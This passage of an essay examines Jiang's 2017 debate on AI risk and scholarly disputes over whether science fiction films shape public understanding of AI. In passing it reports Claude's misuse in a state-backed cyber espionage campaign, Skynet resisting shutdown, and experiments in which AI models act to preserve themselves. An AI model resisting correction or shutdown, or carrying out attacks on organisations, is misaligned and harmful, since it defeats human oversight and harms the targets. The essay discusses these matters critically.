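Some Chinese AI scientists have since moved closer to Jiang's position. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told Shen Qiusha (2023) that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, that companies were experimenting too early and too aggressively, and that even six months would not be enough to prepare. Yicai Global reported that Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, has called for urgent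 global control of AI. Both scientists want precautions in place before AI develops further, though a pause is a milder demand than Jiang's, which is to decide first whether to develop AI at all.

Wei pointed out that countries had passed laws on cloning and suggested one limit for AI: work on brain-like computing might have to slow down or stop when it began to simulate human consciousness. Lin, by contrast, called conscious robots a very important direction for future research and was sure that many countries would invest heavily in them.

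Wei's limit would also be hard to apply. He told the audience that consciousness was one of four unsolved basic questions in science, and that the usual method of taking things apart might not explain it. In 2026, Huang thought AI had no consciousness in the narrow human sense but already responded in ways that resembled it. A regulator would have to decide whether such responses count as consciousness.

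Consciousness may be the wrong threshold for restraining AI. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions. This favours Jiang over Wei, whose approach relied on the risks staying controllable while researchers continued their work. Claude did harm while the question of whether it was conscious remained unsettled. But people chose the targets, so the case doesn't show a machine rebelling. Anthropic also noticed the attacks, which gives less support to Jiang's fear of an undetected change.

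### Lost jobs and gentle extinction

Jiang also worried about the harm machines could do while working as intended. AI experts usually respond to fears of unemployment by saying that new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. Jiang noted that they also say AI could eventually take over more than 90 percent of jobs, and asked whether the new jobs would be among that 90 percent.

The question is a good one, but it doesn't quite expose the contradiction he suggests, because the forecast may cover only today's jobs. The experts would still have to explain why a machine able to do most existing work could not learn the new work too. Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent AI investor, had given a related warning in The New York Times less than two weeks earlier. In an overview of the dispute that July, *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报) reported that Lee considered economic imbalance and a shift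 in global power the greatest present threat.

A personnel manager in the audience described how her company's solar panel factory in Hangzhou had brought in mechanical arms and cut a workshop from over 300 people to 80. Efficiency rose, but the remaining workers took less care and often missed faults. Wei called such changes an unavoidable pain of industrial transition and mentioned factories that could not find enough workers around the Spring Festival. Jiang replied that some people say those who lose their jobs will be comfortable or creative, but that they might also use their unlimited time to accumulate grievances.

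Jiang said that mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and finally lead to AI destroying humanity, but he did not explain how the last step would happen. He advised local governments not to encourage factories to install robots merely to cut costs, though he thought they might consider robots that improved production technology.

Another audience member, who worked in the space industry, asked whether people and machines might evolve together instead of competing. Jiang doubted it. He said that people know who they are through their memories, and that memory implants were among the first things advocates of merging discussed. Someone with implanted memories might no longer know who he was, and others might control his thinking. Jiang therefore thought merging could be just a gentle way of exterminating humanity.

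Jiang's word "extermination" is odd, because everyone survives the process. His actual objection is to people losing control over their own minds, and its strength depends on who chooses the memories. A patient who recovers her own past through an implant has not lost that control. The recent results from real systems don't affect this argument, because it is about what people should value in themselves.

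### A dangerous technology that China cannot avoid

Jiang said that some technologies had to be stopped at the source. Lin's main reply was that American and British scientists would carry on regardless, and that a country that stopped would end up like China a century ago, backward and beaten. Lin had already given even odds on whether people would wipe out the machines or the machines would wipe out people. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should build them.

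But Jiang conceded that if the Chinese didn't do it, others would. He recalled that Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to pursue the atomic bomb because Nazi Germany was working on one. Late in life Einstein signed a declaration against the use of nuclear weapons because, in Jiang's view, he recognised that he had been forced to do something evil. Jiang's book *今天让科学做什么* ("What to Let Science Do Today") sorts science and technology into four types, including one that is contested and unnecessary and one that is contested but now unavoidable. He put AI in the latter. If China developed military AI, he said, it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the country's Cold War programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

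Jiang can consistently say that governments should stop contested technologies nobody needs, and that AI would be worth stopping too if every country stopped together, but that each has to continue for its own protection until they do. His tiger argument then no longer guides China's decision, because he wanted people to decide before raising the animal and now says that other countries have decided for them. If every government reasons this way, their shared belief that AI is unavoidable makes it unavoidable.

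Lin has described governments' behaviour well so far. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University's centre for international security and strategy (Tsinghua CISS, 2025), experts at one conference after another agree on the risks and call for cooperation, but fierce competition resumes as soon as the panels end. That supports his forecast but doesn't make the competition safe. Einstein's case should also make governments wary of acting on fear of a rival, since Germany never came close to a bomb.

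Wang Qian and Zhang Wei suggest a middle course in their article on the "possible" and the "ought" in AI. They agree with Jiang that people should not do everything that is technically possible, but they propose assessing decisions in advance, adjusting the rules as the technology develops and pausing at each stage to reconsider. A country that believes it cannot stop developing AI could still take these steps. A search found no statement by Jiang on AI after the round table, so it is unclear whether he would now settle for this approach.

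The comparison with the bomb weakens Jiang's case more than the concession does. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two scholars of public affairs at his own university, warn against modelling AI governance on nuclear arms control. They argue that the comparison hides differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world, and that thinking in terms of two superpowers leaves out everyone else. One of those differences is central to Jiang's case. A government can lock a bomb away and rely on it to deter an enemy, but according to Jiang, a sufficiently intelligent machine might escape its builder's control, and a Chinese machine that did so would endanger China as well.

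## Whether science fiction films inform or mislead people about AI

Jiang fears a machine that escapes its builder's control, which is also the plot of many films, and some scholars think this should make people suspicious of the fear. Two of them, the philosopher Xu Yingjin and the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan, argue that fiction has given the public, and even researchers, a false picture of AI. Neither mentions Jiang, but he uses fiction to argue about real machines, which both warn against.

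### What films get wrong about the technology

Xu starts from a conflict he finds in every film about AI. As drama, the film needs characters the audience can care about, but he thinks that as science fiction it should also teach some science. The science of AI is mostly mathematics, and he doubts that any audience would sit through five minutes on a neural network. Filmmakers therefore drop the algorithms and use the robots the public already imagines. A robot is easy to turn into a character, so the writers give it a personality and values, which takes the film even further from real AI.

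Xu finds three common errors in science fiction films. One is that AI normally has a human body, like David, the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). Most AI has no body at all, and Unimate, an early robot on a General Motors assembly line, was little more than an arm with a gripper. Filmmakers use human bodies because an actor costs less than a working machine and viewers readily believe that anything roughly human in shape has a mind. Xu complains that this hides the work programmers must do to give a real system each of its abilities.

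Another error is what he calls the "God's eye", a machine that understands human affairs as a whole and oppresses individuals for the greater good. His main example is VIKI, the company computer in *I, Robot*. Xu objects that computing power is not knowledge. A computer can work out a missile's path only after people have supplied a theory of aerodynamics, and people have no agreed theory of ethics to supply. He also attacks VIKI's reasoning, which he summarises as a claim that the world has too many people for its resources. He replies that people produce resources too, and that ageing populations may shrink. In the film, however, VIKI cites wars, pollution and humanity's habit of endangering itself, not overpopulation. A powerful machine could also do harm without flawless knowledge, by acting confidently on wrong conclusions.

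The last error is showing machines that easily talk and share feelings with people. In *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Xu wrote in August 2022 that existing technology could hardly produce software that talked so freely. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, so the film was a better guide to the near future than Xu was. Xu's point about feelings is stronger. As he says, a machine that recognises happy faces may never have been happy itself.

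Xu then looks for the same errors outside the cinema. In 2017, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face, although he thinks it had none of the understanding a citizen needs. DeepMind arranged a live broadcast of AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, and viewers who watched Ke's expressions could imagine that he was playing a person. Xu also thinks that supporters of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots picture something like the drones in *Oblivion* (2013), which hunt people without human control. He replies that commanders would still choose where a real drone flew and what it could attack.

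These examples show that news coverage and activism can resemble films, but they don't show that films caused either. Xu also credits films with making AI famous, which indirectly won it support from business and government, but he complains that they create needless hope as well as needless panic.

He proposes *Moneyball* (2011), in which a baseball team chooses its players with the help of an algorithm, as a better model. Jiang would not accept that a science fiction film must teach its viewers science, since accuracy is not one of his tests. *Moneyball* might still serve as a platform for thought, because viewers can argue about whether the team was right to trust the algorithm over the old scouts' judgement. But once Jiang says that *Lucy* illustrates how real machines will develop, he cannot dismiss accuracy altogether, and Xu is entitled to ask whether the film's picture is correct.

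### Fiction that people take literally

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, objects less to the stories than to how people read them. Her title uses the film *A.I.*'s words for living and mechanical beings. She traces the fear of superintelligence to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a satire in which people apply Darwin's theory to machines, panic, and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler explained that he was mocking a bad analogy.

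Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in 1951 when he predicted that machines would eventually take control. Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and researchers have been trying to match HAL ever since. In Heffernan's account, scientists and storytellers have borrowed from one another for decades without adding much evidence.

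She calls the result a myth, meaning a fiction that people no longer recognise as fiction. She thinks this myth suits the AI industry because it directs attention to rogue machines and away from the companies' own conduct. The harms she says are neglected include biased data, surveillance, hidden and poorly recognised labour, and heavy use of resources during a climate crisis. She accepts that some people sincerely fear a malevolent AI, but regards their fear as an unconscious way to avoid responsibility for this damage. She reads *A.I.*, which Kubrick developed and Spielberg completed after his death, as a dark fairy tale about such a company, which sells robot children while the sea covers Manhattan.

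An idea can come from a satirical novel like Butler's and still be true. In the passage Heffernan quotes, Turing gives reasons for his view, including that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Those reasons need an answer whatever Butler intended. Heffernan's claim about unconscious motives is also very hard to test, because a believer's denial could count as further proof. Her claim that the myth distracts people is more useful, because researchers can measure distraction. Jiang is a poor example of it, because at the round table he talked about factory workers losing their jobs as well as about extinction.

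### Jiang's defence of speculation

During the audience discussion in July 2017, somebody asked whether scientists and philosophers were looking for different kinds of truth. Lin, the brain researcher, replied that early people could understand the world only by speculating, and that nobody could tell whether the results were right until there were experiments. Lin said that mathematics, physics, biology and psychology had left philosophy one after another, and that science takes over from philosophy wherever it can test ideas. *Wenhui Bao* also printed Jiang's reply that the opposite had happened. He said that Stephen Hawking had returned many fields to philosophers late in life, and had found that people can never know the true nature of the external world. They have only pictures of it, today's picture is not final, and in philosophy all the pictures are equally reasonable.

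Hawking is an odd source of support for Jiang, because *The Grand Design*, the book Jiang cited, declares near its beginning that philosophy is dead. Its theory also treats two pictures of the world as equally good only when both agree with observation, and no film has passed that test. Jiang didn't need Hawking's support, because Lin had already agreed that people could always speculate about things science could not yet reach. Superintelligence was one of those things in 2017, since nobody could experiment on one.

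Jiang added that the results of speculation are neither right nor wrong, true nor false. This position is workable for film criticism, but it creates a bigger problem for his views on policy. He wants governments to stop some technologies at the source because of what they might do, and that argument requires some speculations to be more likely than others.

Wei, the computer scientist who disagreed with Jiang about risk, also used films in his arguments. He opened his lecture by asking whether the judgement day of *The Terminator* was approaching, but spent most of it explaining how limited AI still was. In the round table, which *Wenhui Bao* printed a day earlier, he cited *I, Robot* and *A.I.* to support his proposal that research should stop short of human consciousness. In *I, Robot*, as he recalled, a company wants to destroy the only robot that has become self-aware and can dream.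 In *A.I.*, a robot boy outlives his parents and sinks himself in the sea from grief.

Wei remembered *A.I.* loosely, since David goes into the sea after he finds that the company has made many copies of him. *I, Robot* also gives his proposal little support, because the self-aware robot, Sonny, helps people defeat VIKI. Still, both examples concern what happens to the robot, so they can work as moral cases even if nobody ever builds such a robot. Xu uses the same two films as examples of technical error, and Heffernan reads one of them as an attack on the industry. Because people draw such different lessons from the same films, anyone who cites a film in an argument has to defend the lesson separately.

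### *The Terminator* as an introduction

In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the American commentator Matthew Yglesias defends *The Terminator*, the film that AI researchers complain about most. He thinks they focus on the wrong part of it. He considers the android with a shotgun a distraction, along with the objection that real AI can barely control a body. For him, the important part is Skynet's offscreen nuclear attack on the people it should have defended. *Terminator 2* (1991) gives Skynet a different motive. Skynet learns so fast that its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it attacks to survive.

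Yglesias considers this a decent outline of the alignment problem, which is how to design a superintelligent machine without accidentally causing a catastrophe. He also likes the politics of the series. The heroine of the second film tries to prevent the war by destroying the research, but the third film reveals that she only delayed the war. He argues that rival armies would keep building such systems, so a country that banned them on its own would be disarming itself. Lin made much the same argument against Jiang, who conceded the point.

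The defence depends on someone explaining the film. Yglesias says that people who use the comparison should make clear that they don't mean androids in the street. He also suggests filming Isaac Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, in which built-in laws stop robots from harming people, because journalists could then write about why such laws would fail in practice. But he admits that he isn't sure public awareness matters much.

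### Prediction, possibility and public opinion

These writers often answer different questions. Xu mostly asks whether films describe real or likely machines, Yglesias whether they point to a danger worth investigating, and Heffernan whether they leave people worrying about the wrong things. A film could do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

The films have mostly predicted AI poorly, with some striking exceptions. The studio's publicity for *2001* promised that everything in it could happen within three decades, but nothing like HAL existed by then. *Her* did much better, but when so many films imagine intelligent machines, a few will come close by luck. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, 2022) analysed 115 fictional AI systems with the help of critics and writers. They think technical inaccuracies may make such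 works unsuitable for serious discussion of future developments, but that the works could help researchers understand how people might react to new machines.

Stories about rogue machines may also help bring about the behavior they describe. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that AI models are trained on such stories and may then act out those roles. If so, a model that behaved like HAL would not be evidence that Kubrick had understood machines, though Mitchell doubts that the reason for its behavior would matter to the people it harmed.

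A possibility raised by a film is worth checking if there is some reason for it apart from the film. *Terminator 2* meets this test because instrumental convergence also suggests that a machine would resist being switched off. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Stone that many experiments have found AI models acting to preserve themselves. Mitchell explains this behaviour differently, and further experiments could help decide between the two explanations. Lin likewise answered a question about the television series *Black Mirror* without relying on the fiction. When someone asked whether people might move their minds into immortal robots, he said that building a conscious robot would not mean anyone could transfer a mind into it. But he thought a conscious robot with the goal of preserving its own body would do everything it could to survive.

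In Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter described a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them, and asking people about science fiction films first did not increase it in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially after those questions, but this doesn't prove that the films changed their minds, since people choose what they watch. The result counts against Xu's suspicion about the campaign. Carpenter concludes that campaigners channel an existing public concern rather than manufacture it, and in *Friday Nerd Blogging* attributes most of the science fiction language to journalists and independent bloggers.

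In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts shared Heffernan's concern about distraction, worrying that talk of superintelligence might draw attention from pressing problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this concern more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while a control group read none. The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of such immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

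This is good evidence against distraction among ordinary readers, at least in the short term. But reading a few headlines is different from watching films over a lifetime, and Heffernan is also concerned with where investors and politicians put their money and time.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, come closer to examining the effect of films over many years. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. None were studying science or technology. Fifty mentioned science fiction without being asked, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it.

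The films had a stronger effect on what the students could picture. The students described machine dictatorships easily, but their good futures were vague or close to the present, with smart homes and robots that washed the dishes. They usually placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. The sample is small and the students were reporting their own influences, but the finding should worry Jiang. He wants people to think about the dangers of AI before it becomes powerful, and these films may lead them to imagine those dangers arriving only after their own lifetimes.

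A survey can't show whether a change in opinion is in the right direction, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. A film that frightens people helps them if Jiang is right about the danger and misleads them if Xu is right.

### Machines, makers and owners

Nie Xinru distinguishes films that express fear of technology from "American-style" films, in which powerful people are to blame. This distinction bears on another weakness in Jiang's readings. Nie compares films on the same subject from different years. In *The 6th Day* (2000), a man comes home to find his clone celebrating his birthday with his family. One of them has to leave, which can't be made fair, so cloning itself is part of the problem. In *Gemini Man* (2019), a man and his clone end on good terms, and the villains are powerful people who want to use clones in war.

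Jiang places *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* in the older, anxious tradition. He considers *Transcendence* American-style because the uploaded scientist heals the sick while the government and army behave cruelly. *I, Robot* has some of both, with VIKI as a threat and Sonny standing above the other robots at the end, almost like a god.

Jiang reads films as if they all belonged to the anxious tradition, so he seldom asks who would own the machine. His tiger comparison also leaves out the owner, since a tiger hunts for itself. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom Stone also interviewed, suspects that people who fear a ruthless AI imagine it with the values of startup founders, who want growth at any cost. If Chiang is right, some of what Jiang fears in machines is the conduct of companies, which governments could regulate now.

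But Nie does not recommend the American-style films as a cure. He cites the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who argued that those who fund research are buying power, not truth, and concludes that it is rather naive to separate a technology from the people who control it. Lin relied on that separation at the round table when he said that harm comes from the people who use science, not from scientists. His argument excuses the people who build a technology, just as blaming only the machine excuses its owners. Jiang already had an example that avoids both mistakes in *Person of Interest*, where a machine's conduct depends on the restraints its maker chose to build in.
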